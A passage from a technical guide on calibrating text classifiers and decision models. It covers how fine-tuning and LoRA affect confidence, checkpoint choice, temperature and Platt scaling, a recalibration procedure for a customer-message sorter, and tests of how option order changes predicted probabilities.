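| Model | Examples | Passes | Examples per million parameters | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3, 8B | 57,185 | 1 | 7 | 0.200 | 0.006 |
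| Ministral 3, 3B | 57,185 | 1 | 19 | 0.165 | 0.009 |
| Llama3.1-8B, research ideas | 10,619 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.155 | 0.121 |
| Qwen3-8B, research ideas | 10,619 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.094 | 0.139 |
| Laya, all examples | 2,818 | 4 | 7 | not reported | 0.070 |
| Laya, smallest set | 143 | 54 | 0.4 | not reported | 0.206 |

(The research-idea models saw each pair twice in their single pass, once in each order.)

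The number of passes has the clearest connection to the mechanism. During the first pass, every example is new to the model, so the training loss is in effect a held-out loss. If the model is too confident, training on its mistakes lowers its confidence. By the second pass, it has partly memorized the answers and can lower the loss by becoming more confident in them. A single pass doesn't guarantee calibration, though, as Qwen3-8B shows.

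The amount of training data relative to model size doesn't fully explain the differences in calibration. The larger Ministral model and Laya trained on all its data both had about 7 examples per million parameters, but their calibration errors differ by a factor of more than ten. A very low ratio is still risky, because the model can memorise the examples if training goes on for long.

Noise in the task limits overconfidence only until the model memorises the training labels. Two readers with similar histories may react differently to the same comment, so on a first pass the model is often wrong and learns moderate probabilities. If it memorised the training cases over further passes, its confidence would approach 100% while its accuracy on new readers stayed near 76%, a gap of 24 points. On a task where it could reach 97% accuracy, the gap could reach only 3 points. This is an inference,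 because none of these studies varied noise and the number of passes together.

A model that starts with a large calibration error has more to gain from fine-tuning. All three models in the table that started above 0.15 improved, and the one that started at 0.094 got worse. The smallest Qwen3 model that Yaldiz and colleagues trained on ordinary labels also started with a large calibration error, and it lost most of that error with only 500 training examples per task. The same training run can thus improve calibration relative to an overconfident instruction-tuned model and harm it relative to an earlier stage of the run, so studies that use different baselines can correctly report opposite effects.

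### Low-rank fine-tuning

Many developers train only a small part of the model. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the original weights W stay fixed, and training adds a correction made from two narrow matrices:

W′ = W + αAB

Here α is a fixed scale. If W is 768 × 768 and the rank is 8, A and B together contain 12,288 numbers, about 2% of the 589,824 in W. With so few numbers to adjust, the model might memorise less and stay better calibrated.

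Trojan and Gebala compared LoRA with full fine-tuning of RoBERTa on six language tasks, with mixed results. On the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, LoRA had an ECE of 0.036, compared with 0.072 for full fine-tuning, and was slightly more accurate. But full fine-tuning had the lower ECE on film reviews and on one test of whether a sentence follows from another.

They also tried a stricter limit, using a second small network to generate the matrices A and B for all layers. In one version, they fixed A at its random starting values, so training could change only B.

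| Task | Version | Task score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | A and B trained | 64.4 | 0.119 |
| | Only B trained | 60.7 | 0.100 |
| Film reviews | A and B trained | 94.8 | 0.040 |
| | Only B trained | 94.6 | 0.028 |

(The score is accuracy in percent for the reviews, and for grammar a correlation between predictions and labels, multiplied by 100.)

Fixing A lowered ECE on both tasks but also reduced accuracy, especially on grammar. With a simpler generating network, fixing A worsened both the task score and ECE, so limiting what is trained doesn't reliably improve calibration. Longer training worsened calibration in every version, even where the task score was still improving.

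LoRA doesn't prevent severe overconfidence either. Xie and colleagues used it to train the Llama3-8B model whose ECE was 0.172 after fine-tuning. Yousefiramandi and Cooney trained a 3-billion-parameter classifier with LoRA and measured an ECE of 0.094 when it chose among five options. They consider this good enough to accept answers automatically above 90% confidence without recalibration. That seems optimistic, because confidence and accuracy differ by about nine points on average. The figure also comes from a single run, with no measurement from before fine-tuning to compare it with.

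### Choosing when to stop

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in training. The developer has to choose one of them, and the usual rule is to take the one with the lowest log loss on held-out messages. Berta and colleagues show that this rule can stop too early. They divide the held-out loss into two parts:

loss = calibration error + refinement error

Refinement error is the loss that would remain after the best possible recalibration, and it measures how well the model separates the options. For the Brier score, it equals uncertainty minus resolution. Calibration error and refinement error usually reach their lowest values at different points in training, so the checkpoint with the lowest total loss is a compromise between them. Recalibrating after training can remove much of the calibration error, but no adjustment to the probabilities can reduce the refinement error.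 Berta and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the checkpoint with the lowest refinement error and recalibrating it, an approach they call "refine, then calibrate".

The developer fits a temperature at every checkpoint and compares the log losses after applying it. Here is an invented run on a yes/no task, in which any given checkpoint is equally confident on every message.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Confidence | Log loss | Log loss after scaling | Brier score |
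|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 78% | 0.502 | 0.500 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 84% | 88% | 0.447 | 0.440 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 86% | 96% | 0.486 | 0.405 | 0.130 |
| 4 | 85% | 99% | 0.699 | 0.423 | 0.147 |

A developer who wants the smallest calibration error would choose checkpoint 1, and one who uses ordinary log loss would choose checkpoint 2. Checkpoint 3 is the best choice if recalibration follows, because it separates the options better than the others and its ten points of overconfidence are easy to correct. It also has the best plain Brier score. Berta and colleagues suggest the Brier score for people who don't want to fit a temperature each time, because it is less sensitive than log loss to changes in calibration.

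They tested the rule on image classifiers and on 196 tabular datasets. It usually gave a lower final log loss than choosing by ordinary log loss and then recalibrating, although the results were less clear on small datasets. Choosing by accuracy often gave poor log loss on the tabular data, even after recalibration. They didn't test the rule on text, but they cite earlier work by Ranjan and others that found similar gains in the instruction tuning of language models.

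Xie and colleagues instead try to preserve the early calibration. They save an early checkpoint, then add two penalties that keep the model's probabilities close to that checkpoint's predictions and to probabilities derived from its internal features. On ARC-Challenge, this cut the ECE from 0.172 to 0.036 and lowered accuracy from 81.3% to 80.9%. Using a late checkpoint as the reference gave an ECE of 0.097. Their main comparison leaves out temperature scaling, so it doesn't show whether the extra training is worthwhile when a developer can recalibrate.

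For the message sorter, the whole procedure could look like this:

1. Divide the labelled messages into training, validation and test sets, keeping all of a customer's messages in the same set.
2. Measure the model before fine-tuning, then save a checkpoint several times during each pass.
3. At each checkpoint, record accuracy, log loss and the Brier score on the validation set, with a separate Brier score for threats.
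4. Fit a temperature on the validation set and record the log loss after scaling. Choose the checkpoint where this is lowest.
5. Repeat the training with at least three random seeds.
6. Recalibrate the chosen model and evaluate it once on the test set.

If log loss rises while accuracy holds, the logits are probably growing too large, and recalibration may be enough. If log loss after scaling also rises, further training is making the model worse at separating the options. This can happen at any stage. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones less well after the final pass than after the first in 110 of 216 comparisons. Only two of the differences were statistically significant, so there was no general trend, but the ranking could change sharply from one pass to the next.

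Several seeds are necessary because runs with similar accuracy can make different predictions. Laya's four runs on the full data had accuracies within 0.1 points of one another, but pairs of runs disagreed on an average of 9.5% of the test items. Some runs also fail completely. In Yousefiramandi and Cooney's main comparison, four of the eight runs of their 3-billion-parameter classifier never learned the task properly.

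Checking the validation labels matters more than checking the training labels. With 10% random errors in its data, Laya lost almost no accuracy, but its confidence ended up below its accuracy. Fitting a temperature on faulty labels adds to this underconfidence, so if the company can have people check only a few hundred labels, it should start with the validation and test sets.

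## Recalibrating a trained classifier

Recalibration leaves the trained model unchanged and adds a small function that converts its probabilities into better calibrated ones. The developer fits this function on the recalibration set, which consists of labelled messages that the model hasn't trained on. The method works with any classifier that returns probabilities, including a hosted decision model that the company can't retrain.

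### Temperature scaling

The most common method divides every logit by one positive number, the temperature T, before the softmax. Here are the results for a message with logits of 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | First option | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 (no change) | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

A temperature T above 1 corrects overconfidence by bringing the probabilities closer together, while one below 1 corrects underconfidence. For two options with logits zᵢ and zⱼ, the ratio of their probabilities is exp((zᵢ − zⱼ)/T). If zᵢ is larger, this ratio is above 1 at every temperature, so the temperature can't change the ranking of the options or the accuracy.

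If a service returns only probabilities, the developer can raise each one to the power 1/T and divide the results by their sum. This gives the same probabilities as dividing the logits by T.

Temperature scaling can change the order of messages ranked by confidence, though not for yes/no questions. Suppose one message has probabilities of 0.82, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.06, and another has 0.70, 0.30, 0 and 0. At a temperature of 2, their top probabilities become 0.55 and 0.60, so the second message now ranks higher.

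To fit the temperature, the developer calculates the average log loss on the recalibration set for many values of T and keeps the value with the lowest loss. A simple search works because the loss has only one minimum. At that point,

average logit of the correct option = average of Σₖ pₖzₖ

The right-hand side is the average logit that the correct options would have if the model's probabilities were accurate. In an overconfident model, their actual average logit is lower, and raising T lowers the right-hand side until the two match.

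If the model classifies every recalibration message correctly, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the search has no best value to find. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) adds a small smoothing term to prevent this.

A single temperature can't correct every error. Suppose a classifier gives three options logits of 2, 1 and 0 for every message in a large group, and the options are correct for 50%, 20% and 30% of the messages. The best temperature is about 3.3, which gives probabilities of 44%, 32% and 24%. This improves the log loss but leaves the second and third options in the wrong order.

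### Corrections with more parameters

Platt scaling is a two-parameter correction for yes/no questions. It multiplies the logit L = ln(q / (1 − q)) of the stated probability q by a number a and adds a constant b:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aL + b)))

Suppose a classifier gives some messages a 2% probability of being threats when 10% of them are, and gives others 98%, which is accurate. A temperature of 1.77 would raise the first group to 10% but lower the second to 90%. Platt scaling with a = 0.78 and b = 0.85 raises the first group to 10% and keeps the second at 98%.

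Histogram binning sorts messages into bins by confidence and replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never falls as confidence rises, by merging neighbouring groups whose accuracies are in the wrong order. Here is an example with 20 messages per group:

| Original confidence | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
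| Accuracy | 50% | 70% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Histogram binning | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Both methods can discard useful differences in confidence. Suppose a classifier labels 100 messages with a confidence of 0.86 and gets 85 right, and labels another 100 with a confidence of 0.96 and gets 95 right. If both groups fall in one bin, all 200 messages get a confidence of 0.90. The ECE drops from 0.01 to 0, but the Brier score (confidence version) rises from 0.088 to 0.090 because the classifier no longer separates the two groups.

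With several options, vector scaling gives each option its own multiplier and constant, so option k gets the logit vₖzₖ + bₖ. This would fully correct the example with true frequencies of 50%, 20% and 30%. Matrix scaling makes each new logit a weighted sum of all the old ones plus a constant. For K options it has K(K + 1) parameters, which is 20 for the message sorter and 6,006 for the 77 banking categories. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) compares it to adding another layer to the network and warns of overfitting. Dirichlet calibration reduces that risk by penalizing large constants and large weights between different options.

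Berta and colleagues' structured matrix scaling starts with an ordinary temperature and then fits the matrix, with penalties that weaken as the recalibration set grows. With few labels, the result therefore stays close to plain temperature scaling.

### How many labels each method needs

Khan and Misri tested four of these methods on the decision model Laya, grouping questions that had a similar number of options. They measured how many labelled questions per group each method needed to bring the average ECE below 65% of its original value.

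| Method | Fitted numbers | Labels needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 10 |
| Platt scaling | 2 | 20 |
| Histogram binning | 1 per bin | 40 |
| Isotonic regression | 1 per step | 80 |
| Vector scaling | 2K | not tested |
| Matrix or Dirichlet scaling | K(K + 1) | not tested |

These counts come from one model and one set of questions, so they are only a rough guide. Zhang and colleagues recommend 100 to 500 labelled examples per question for fitting a single temperature. Temperature scaling lowered the average calibration error of eleven models from 0.223 to 0.088 on 20 banking categories.

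For a rare option, the number of positive cases matters more than the number of messages. If the developer fits only the constant b for threats, the standard error of b is at least about 1/√n, where n is the number of labelled threats. With five threats, the corrected odds could be off by a factor of 2.4 in either direction (95% range). With 25 threats the factor is about 1.5, and with 100 it is about 1.2. A single temperature for all four options needs fewer labels, but it depends mostly on the common options and may leave the threat probabilities wrong.

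### Which methods work best

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. It ranked the methods by how much they improved the Brier score on test data, so a method is penalized for discarding useful differences between predictions.

For yes/no questions, the three best methods on average were Platt scaling on the logits and two similar methods, quadratic scaling and beta calibration. Quadratic scaling adds a term in L², and beta calibration gives ln q and ln(1 − q) separate weights. Applying the Platt formula directly to probabilities, as scikit-learn's implementation does, made older models for tabular data worse.

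With more options, structured matrix scaling ranked first, followed by its vector version and then ordinary vector scaling. Plain matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration hardly improved on a single temperature, despite their many parameters. Binning methods often scored worse than no recalibration, although they ranked well on ECE, as in the example of the 200 messages.

The benefit of recalibration depended heavily on the original model. On older models for tabular data, recalibration helped little: the best yes/no methods beat about 60% of their competitors, while the uncorrected probabilities beat about 50%. On image classifiers, the best methods beat over 80% and the uncorrected probabilities beat under 20%.

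CalArena includes no language models, so its ranking may not hold for text classifiers. Developers can run the comparison on their own predictions with the code in probkit's *CalArena* repository and the open-source package probmetrics, which implements all the methods.

### Recalibrating Laya

Khan and Misri's tutorial applies the whole process to the released English version of Laya. It uses the same 1,065 test questions as their fine-tuning study. The questions cover topics such as support messages, hardware faults, sentiment and urgency.

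The pooled ECE was 0.073, but the average ECE over four groups of questions was 0.143, because errors cancelled in pooling, as in the earlier example. The factors in this table multiply the temperature that Laya already applies.

| Group | Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Best factor | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, 3 to 5 options | 681 | 68.7% | 63.3% | 0.75 | 0.054 | 0.051 |
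| Choice, 12 options | 270 | 72.2% | 94.7% | 4.20 | 0.225 | 0.059 |
| Score, 3 to 5 levels | 89 | 58.4% | 66.7% | 1.03 | 0.137 | 0.116 |
| Yes/no | 25 | 96.0% | 84.3% | 0.47 | 0.154 | 0.068 |

A single factor for all the questions was 2.43, and it raised the pooled ECE to 0.173. It was too low for the 12-option questions, and it further lowered the confidence of the largest group, which was already underconfident. The log loss for right and wrong answers still improved from 0.694 to 0.660, while the Brier score worsened from 0.184 to 0.219. This is probably because log loss penalizes near-certain mistakes so heavily that reducing them in the 12-option group outweighed the harm elsewhere.

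With one factor per group, the average ECE over the groups fell from 0.143 to 0.073. The pooled ECE, which happened to start at 0.073, fell to 0.039. Ten labelled questions per group were enough to bring the average down to 0.089.

Khan and Misri obtained the "after" figures by cross-fitting. They split the questions into five parts, fitted the correction on four and applied it to the fifth, then repeated this until every part had served as the test. Results without cross-fitting can be misleading. Isotonic regression had an average ECE of 0 on the questions used to fit it, but 0.108 when cross-fitted.

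The random split also affects which method looks best. Histogram binning did best on the first split, but over ten splits Platt scaling had the lowest average ECE, at 0.046. The other three methods averaged between 0.074 and 0.078. Platt scaling needed about 40 labels per group to outperform temperature scaling.

Random splits still put similar questions on both sides of the split. When Khan and Misri instead left out one of the seven question sets at a time, the average ECE fell only to 0.099, and the error rose on two of the sets. They repeated the test on 33 versions of Laya, most of them fine-tuned. Using one temperature per group helped 31 versions with random splits but only 21 with a whole set left out.

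### Settings that change the result

Laya's configuration file stores a temperature of 0.1006 for questions with 11 or more options, which would multiply their logits by about ten. The software limits temperatures to between 0.5 and 5, so it uses 0.5, which doubles the logits. Multiplying 0.5 by Khan and Misri's factor of 4.20 gives a temperature of 2.10. A developer who multiplied the stored value instead would get 0.42, which the software would raise to 0.5, leaving the model as overconfident as before.

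Rounding the saved probabilities makes the factor uncertain. They were saved to four decimals, and 99% of the 12-option questions had at least one option at exactly zero. Replacing these zeros with a billionth gave a factor of 4.20, while replacing them with 0.00005 gave 2.25. The calibration error after correction was nearly the same with either replacement. Saving the raw logits avoids the problem.

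Laya also returns two confidence fields. "answer_confidence" is the top option's probability, and on choice and score questions, "confidence" is the entropy measure described earlier. Accuracy on these questions was 68.8%. "answer_confidence" averaged 71.8%, with an ECE of 0.072, while "confidence" averaged 46.9%, with an ECE of 0.307, so the developer should recalibrate "answer_confidence".

### What recalibration added to automatic answers

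Khan and Misri then let Laya answer automatically when its confidence was above a cut-off, chosen so that at most 10% of those answers would be wrong. The results are averages over ten random splits.

| Rule | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off, original confidence | 6.9% | 13.0% | 0 of 10 |
| One cut-off, recalibrated confidence | 46.3% | 10.5% | 0 of 10 |
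| One cut-off per group, original confidence | 45.4% | 10.3% | 4 of 10 |

The single cut-off on the original scores had to be so high to exclude confident mistakes on the 12-option questions that it excluded nearly all the other questions too. Nearly all of the improvement came from treating the groups separately, which a developer can do without recalibrating. Recalibration lets the company use one cut-off for every group and gives it probabilities it can combine with costs.

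Neither improved rule reliably met the target. After recalibration, 15% of the automatic answers to 12-option questions were still wrong, because temperature scaling does little to separate confident mistakes from confident correct answers.

One temperature per group is also coarse. Among questions with three to five options, Laya was underconfident by 22 points on Japanese texts and overconfident by 15 on Arabic ones. The tutorial checks only the top option's probability, so it doesn't show whether the probabilities of rare options, such as threats, are calibrated. A language model wrote and labelled all the questions, so a company would have to repeat the process on its own messages.

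### Decision models and encoders after recalibration

In their study of emotions in social-media posts, Piccolo and colleagues compared the calibration of three decision models and two fine-tuned encoders, tabularisai and XLM-EMO. They split each test set in half, fitted a temperature on each half and applied it to the other. The Brier scores use Brier's original formula.

| System | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
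|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.098 | 0.047 | 0.286 | 0.270 |
| OpenAI Decisions | 0.090 | 0.041 | 0.280 | 0.265 |
| Strands Decider 2B | 0.088 | 0.037 | 0.301 | 0.292 |
| tabularisai, trained on the same dataset | 0.129 | 0.047 | 0.305 | 0.272 |
| XLM-EMO, trained on the same dataset | 0.134 | 0.052 | 0.308 | 0.267 |
| tabularisai, trained on another dataset | 0.226 | 0.059 | 0.527 | 0.440 |
| XLM-EMO, trained on another dataset | 0.195 | 0.059 | 0.443 | 0.372 |

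Before recalibration, the decision models were better calibrated than both encoders. The encoders needed an average temperature of 2.8, compared with about 1.4 for Jev and OpenAI Decisions. Strands Decider 2B was slightly underconfident and needed 0.8. The encoders were trained with class weights, but correcting for these weights did not change their calibration, so their overconfidence must have another cause.

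The study found no clear difference in ECE after recalibration between the decision models and the encoders trained on the same dataset. A company with such an encoder already has labelled messages, so it can set some aside for recalibration. The decision models' better initial calibration matters most to a company without labels. Some of the remaining error is probably due to chance, because the smallest test set had only 163 posts.

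The last two rows are optimistic because the temperatures were fitted on labelled posts from the new dataset. With a temperature fitted on each encoder's own dataset, the ECE was 0.120 for tabularisai and 0.101 for XLM-EMO, still higher than the decision models' ECE without recalibration.

Strands Decider 2B also had a lower ECE than label scoring with Qwen3.5-2B, which shares its base model, both before recalibration (0.088 versus 0.104) and after it (0.037 versus 0.058). Fitting a single temperature therefore didn't remove the advantage Strands had gained from its training.

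### Combining recalibration with fine-tuning

Fitting a temperature on the messages used for fine-tuning achieves almost nothing. A model trained with cross-entropy is already well calibrated on those messages, so the best temperature comes out close to 1. But setting aside labels for recalibration leaves fewer for training. Estienne and colleagues propose a way to use all the labels for fine-tuning and still fit the temperature on unseen messages:

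1. Fine-tune the model on 70% of the labelled messages.
2. Fit a temperature on that model's predictions for the other 30%.
3. Start again from the original model and fine-tune it on all the messages.
4. Apply the temperature from step 2 to the model from step 3.

This assumes that the two fine-tuned models are about equally overconfident. To test the procedure, Estienne and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B and again measured its log loss relative to that of the constant program. These are the results with their smallest training sets:

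| Task | Training examples | Fine-tuning only | Early stopping | Fine-tuning and temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| News stories | 32 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 56 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Newsgroup posts | 80 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Bank customers' questions | 154 | 1.05 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

Early stopping here means using held-out examples to find the best number of training steps, then retraining on all the data for that many steps. It improved the probabilities but usually led to more classification errors than full fine-tuning. The temperature improved the probabilities further without changing any predicted labels, so the developer didn't have to choose between accuracy and good probabilities.

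A constant for each option had helped the untrained models, but the fine-tuned ones did best with a temperature alone. Estienne and colleagues suggest that during fine-tuning the model learns how common each option is, so only overconfidence is left to correct.

With very few labels, recalibrating an untuned model can be better than fine-tuning if probabilities matter most. On the banking questions, recalibrating with one multiplier and a constant per option gave a relative log loss of 0.60 with 154 examples, much better than the 1.05 from fine-tuning alone. But the untuned model made about a quarter more errors than the fine-tuned one.

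The combined method failed in one case. Qwen2.5-7B had a relative log loss of 0.32 on film reviews before any training. Fine-tuning on 32 examples raised this to 0.45, and adding the temperature raised it to 0.53. The temperature was fitted on only about ten reviews, too few to be reliable. With 512 examples, the combined method reduced the loss to 0.20.

### When recalibration makes a model worse

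Teke found that temperature scaling can reduce calibration error on one set of questions and raise it on another. The first scored version of Teke's Turkish decision model used separate temperatures for choice, yes/no and score questions. These temperatures lowered the model's smooth calibration error from 0.051 to 0.034 on a development set of support questions. But they raised it from 0.027 to 0.045 on 2,311 cases, each of which paired a text with one of four support questions the model had never trained on.

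The released version uses a single temperature of 1.26 and shows the same pattern. Its error fell from 0.050 to 0.038 on the development set but rose from 0.036 to 0.064 on the 2,311 cases. This version had already trained on the four questions, so the result is a weaker test of new questions. Teke didn't calculate intervals for these changes.

Teke's likely explanation is that the temperature was fitted to validation data on which the model was mildly overconfident, and it overcorrected on questions at a different confidence level. If a model answers yes/no validation questions with 90% confidence and 85% accuracy, the best temperature is 1.27. On new questions where the model has 70% confidence and 70% accuracy, this temperature lowers its confidence to 66%, making it underconfident by four points.

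Teke's rule for choosing the temperature was set before the held-out results were known, so the model was released with a temperature of 1.26, although a temperature of 1 (no scaling) would have been better on the held-out questions. Switching to 1 after seeing the results would have made them part of the recalibration data. On a broader Turkish benchmark, the released model was somewhat overconfident even at 1.26.

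### A procedure for the message sorter

1. Set aside a recalibration set, separated by customer like the training and test sets. Don't look at the test results until the end.
2. Save the classifier's raw logits for the recalibration set, or its probabilities with as many decimals as possible.
3. Measure the log loss, Brier score and ECE for each group of messages that may behave differently, such as each language. Leave a group alone if its ECE is no higher than the chance floor.
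4. Cross-fit a single temperature and one temperature per group. Try Platt or vector scaling if there are enough labels. Include the unchanged probabilities in the comparison.
5. Repeat the cross-fitting with several random splits. If the messages come from several sources, also leave out one source at a time.
6. Choose the method with the best Brier score and log loss. If the differences between methods are no larger than the variation between splits, take the simplest one.
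7. Check the threat probabilities separately. If they are still off and there are enough labelled threats, apply Platt scaling to them and multiply the other three probabilities by (1 − new threat probability) / (1 − old threat probability), so that all four add up to 1.
8. Fit the chosen correction on the whole recalibration set, install it and confirm that the running software returns the expected probabilities for a few messages.
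9. Set any tuned cut-offs on the cross-fitted probabilities from the recalibration set. Cut-offs that come from costs, such as 0.048 for threats, stay the same.
10. Run the finished classifier once on the test set and report its scores with and without recalibration.

If the developer changes the correction after seeing the test results, they need a new test set.

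## Testing and removing the effect of option order

Many models give different probabilities when the same options appear in a different order, but a developer fits a recalibration with the options in one order. Order can affect decision models, label scoring and encoders with one marker per option, because they all take the list of options as input. It doesn't affect a classification head, which receives no such list.

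### Changed probabilities and changed answers

In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) call a model order-invariant if each option keeps the same probability in every order. Their tests focus on whether the model keeps choosing the same option, which is a weaker property. A company that acts on the probabilities needs them to stay the same too.

Suppose being listed first adds 0.5 to an option's logit. Without this bonus, a message would get output A from the escalation example, with refund at 90% and threat of harm at 3%. With the bonus, the probability of a threat is 1.9% when refund comes first and 4.9% when threat of harm comes first. Refund ranks highest in every order, so the chosen answer never changes. But the company's threshold is 4.8%, so it escalates the message only when threat of harm comes first.

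### Why order matters

Most generative models process text from left to right, so they process the fourth option with the other three as context, but the first option with none of the others. The same option can therefore get a different score in a different position.

Encoders process the whole input at once, but they also use each word's position. Khan and Logesh L (2026), in *Maya a1*, traced the effect of option order in Laya to this position information. The layers that Laya adds after its encoder contain no position information, so an option's position can influence its logit only through the encoder.

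A model can learn from its training data to favour certain positions. If the correct option comes first more often than in any other position, favouring the first option can lower the model's loss. Laya's training program keeps the options in the order listed in the question unless the developer turns on shuffling, and according to its documentation, this can lead the model to learn a position preference. Balanced data doesn't completely solve the problem. Liu and colleagues trained a model on data with the correct option spread evenly over all positions, and its answers still depended on the order.

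Label letters add their own bias. If a model answers with a letter and the first option is always A, a bias toward the letter looks the same as a bias toward the position. Khan and Logesh L separated the two in Laya by giving all the options the same description and assigning letters to positions at random. With 12 identical options, each position should get 8.3%, but the most favoured got 18% on average and the least favoured got 4%. Laya was also biased toward some letters, but less strongly.

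### How to test for it

1. Take labelled held-out messages and choose a starting order for the options.
2. Run each message K times, where K is the number of options, moving the first option to the end of the list each time. Every option then takes every position exactly once, an arrangement known as a Latin square.
3. Match the returned probabilities to the options by name.
4. Calculate the accuracy, Brier score and calibration error separately for each order.
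5. Calculate the share of messages that the model gets right in every order, and count how often its answer changes.

Here is the test for message A ("You charged me twice and now I can't log in"), with the same bonus of 0.5 for the first position. The correct option is refund, and the Brier scores use Brier's original formula.

| First in the list | Refund | Account access | Technical fault | Threat of harm | Brier score |
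|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 64% | 26% | 9% | 0.7% | 0.20 |
| Account access | 43% | 47% | 10% | 0.8% | 0.56 |
| Technical fault | 49% | 33% | 18% | 0.9% | 0.40 |
| Threat of harm | 52% | 35% | 12% | 1.6% | 0.37 |

The model is right in three of the four orders, so its average accuracy on this message is 75%. Its accuracy under all orders is 0, because that measure requires the right answer in all four.

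The flip rate depends on the definition. Liu and colleagues count the pairs of orders that give different answers, which is three of the six pairs here, or 50%. Khan and Logesh L count the questions whose answer changes in at least one order, which is 100% here. Zhang and colleagues compare the original list with its reverse. Reversing the first row's list puts threat of harm first, and the answer is still refund, so their flip rate is 0%. A fourth method is to count the reordered lists that give a different answer from the original, which is one of the three here, or 33%.

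Some of these measures also depend on how many orders the developer tries. On 270 questions with 12 options, Khan and Logesh L found that Laya changed its answer on 26.7% when they used six orders and on 35.2% when they used 24. Trying two random orders would have revealed about half of the questions that changed with six. Liu and colleagues found that the open model Kev 4B was right in all four rotations on 87.0% of a sample of school science questions, and in all 24 possible orders on 84.3%.

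Piccolo and colleagues note that OpenAI Decisions has no setting that makes its answers repeatable, so the same request can return different answers. A developer using a hosted service should therefore send some messages twice with the options in the same order, and compare the share of answers that change with the flip rate from reordering the options.

### Results for ten decision models

Liu and colleagues tested eight open models, with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, along with Jev and OpenAI Decisions. They used three sets of exam questions (ARC, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro), three sets of customer or voice-assistant requests (BANKING77, MASSIVE and CLINC150), and Mind2Web, where the model chooses the next element to use on a web page. These are the results for the two hosted services, with flip rates over pairs of orders:

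| Dataset | Options | Jev: average accuracy | Right in all orders | Flip rate | OpenAI: average accuracy | Right in all orders | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 4 | 97.8% | 97.4% | 0.6% | 96.4% | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| MMLU | 4 | 91.8% | 90.1% | 2.1% | 85.4% | 77.7% | 10.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | up to 10 | 81.3% | 69.8% | 9.6% | 56.2% | 35.1% | 37.9% |
| Mind2Web | 10 | 54.5% | 46.8% | 8.8% | 51.9% | 34.6% | 21.3% |
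| MASSIVE | 60 | 80.3% | 68.0% | 8.5% | 81.6% | 48.1% | 14.1% |
| BANKING77 | 77 | 80.6% | 67.7% | 7.0% | 76.8% | 46.3% | 15.0% |
| CLINC150 | 151 | 88.3% | 71.4% | 5.4% | 85.6% | 37.8% | 13.5% |

On MMLU-Pro, accuracy under all orders was 13.5% to 64.2% lower than average accuracy, depending on the model. Mammoth, which has 27 billion parameters, had the smallest drop. Larger models tended to be more stable, but size did not guarantee stability. Mammoth's drop was only about 3 points smaller than that of d3-nano, which has 2.2 billion parameters.

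Liu and colleagues tested the effect of longer lists by adding wrong options to the same 200 CLINC150 questions. OpenAI Decisions kept 97.8% of its average accuracy under all orders with 4 options, and 44.2% with all 151.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of longer lists, because the number of orders grew with the number of options. The model had to be right in all 4 orders with 4 options, and in all 151 orders with 151. A model with an independent 1% chance of error in each order would be right every time on 96% of questions with 4 options, but on only 22% with 151. The flip rate doesn't have this problem, because it compares only two orders. For the 151 options it is 13.5%, so two different orders give different answers for about one question in seven. That is a serious weakness, but a much smaller one than the 44.2% suggests.

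A user whose program sends each message once, with the options in a random order, will get the average accuracy, not the lower accuracy under all orders. The lower figure is the share of messages that the model classifies correctly in every order.

Small instabilities add up when a program makes several decisions in a row. On web tasks with at least five steps, eight of the ten models kept less than half of their average success rate under all orders by the fifth step. Mammoth, the most stable, fell from 88.8% at the first step to 53.8% at the fifth.

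### Which questions change

Khan and Logesh L studied in more detail how option order affects Laya's answers, using 951 machine-labelled questions with 3, 5 or 12 options. They then fine-tuned Laya on the 2,818 examples from the earlier study of training set size. The flip rate here is the share of questions whose answer changed in at least one order.

| Version of Laya | Flip rate | Average accuracy |
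|---|---|---|
| As released | 25.8% | 69.1% |
| Fine-tuned, options in a fixed order | 11.4% | 86.6% |
| Fine-tuned, options shuffled | 7.2% | 86.3% |
| Fine-tuned, options hidden from one another | 0.5% | 86.0% |

Most of the improvement came from training on the task itself. Shuffling the options probably lowered the flip rate by about 3 points. Over several runs with different random seeds, the flip rate averaged 8.5% with shuffling (range 7.2% to 9.6%) and 11.3% without it (range 8.6% to 13.8%). The larger estimate of 4.2 points compares only one training run of each kind.

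Answers changed mostly when the model was unsure. Khan and Logesh L divided the questions into thirds by the released model's average confidence. The flip rate was 54% in the least confident third, 16% in the middle third and 8% in the most confident third. A simple logit bonus would produce this pattern. For message A, refund leads account access by 0.4, so a bonus of 0.5 for account access can put it ahead. For message B ("Please refund the duplicate charge"), refund leads by 4.4 and the same bonus can't change the answer.

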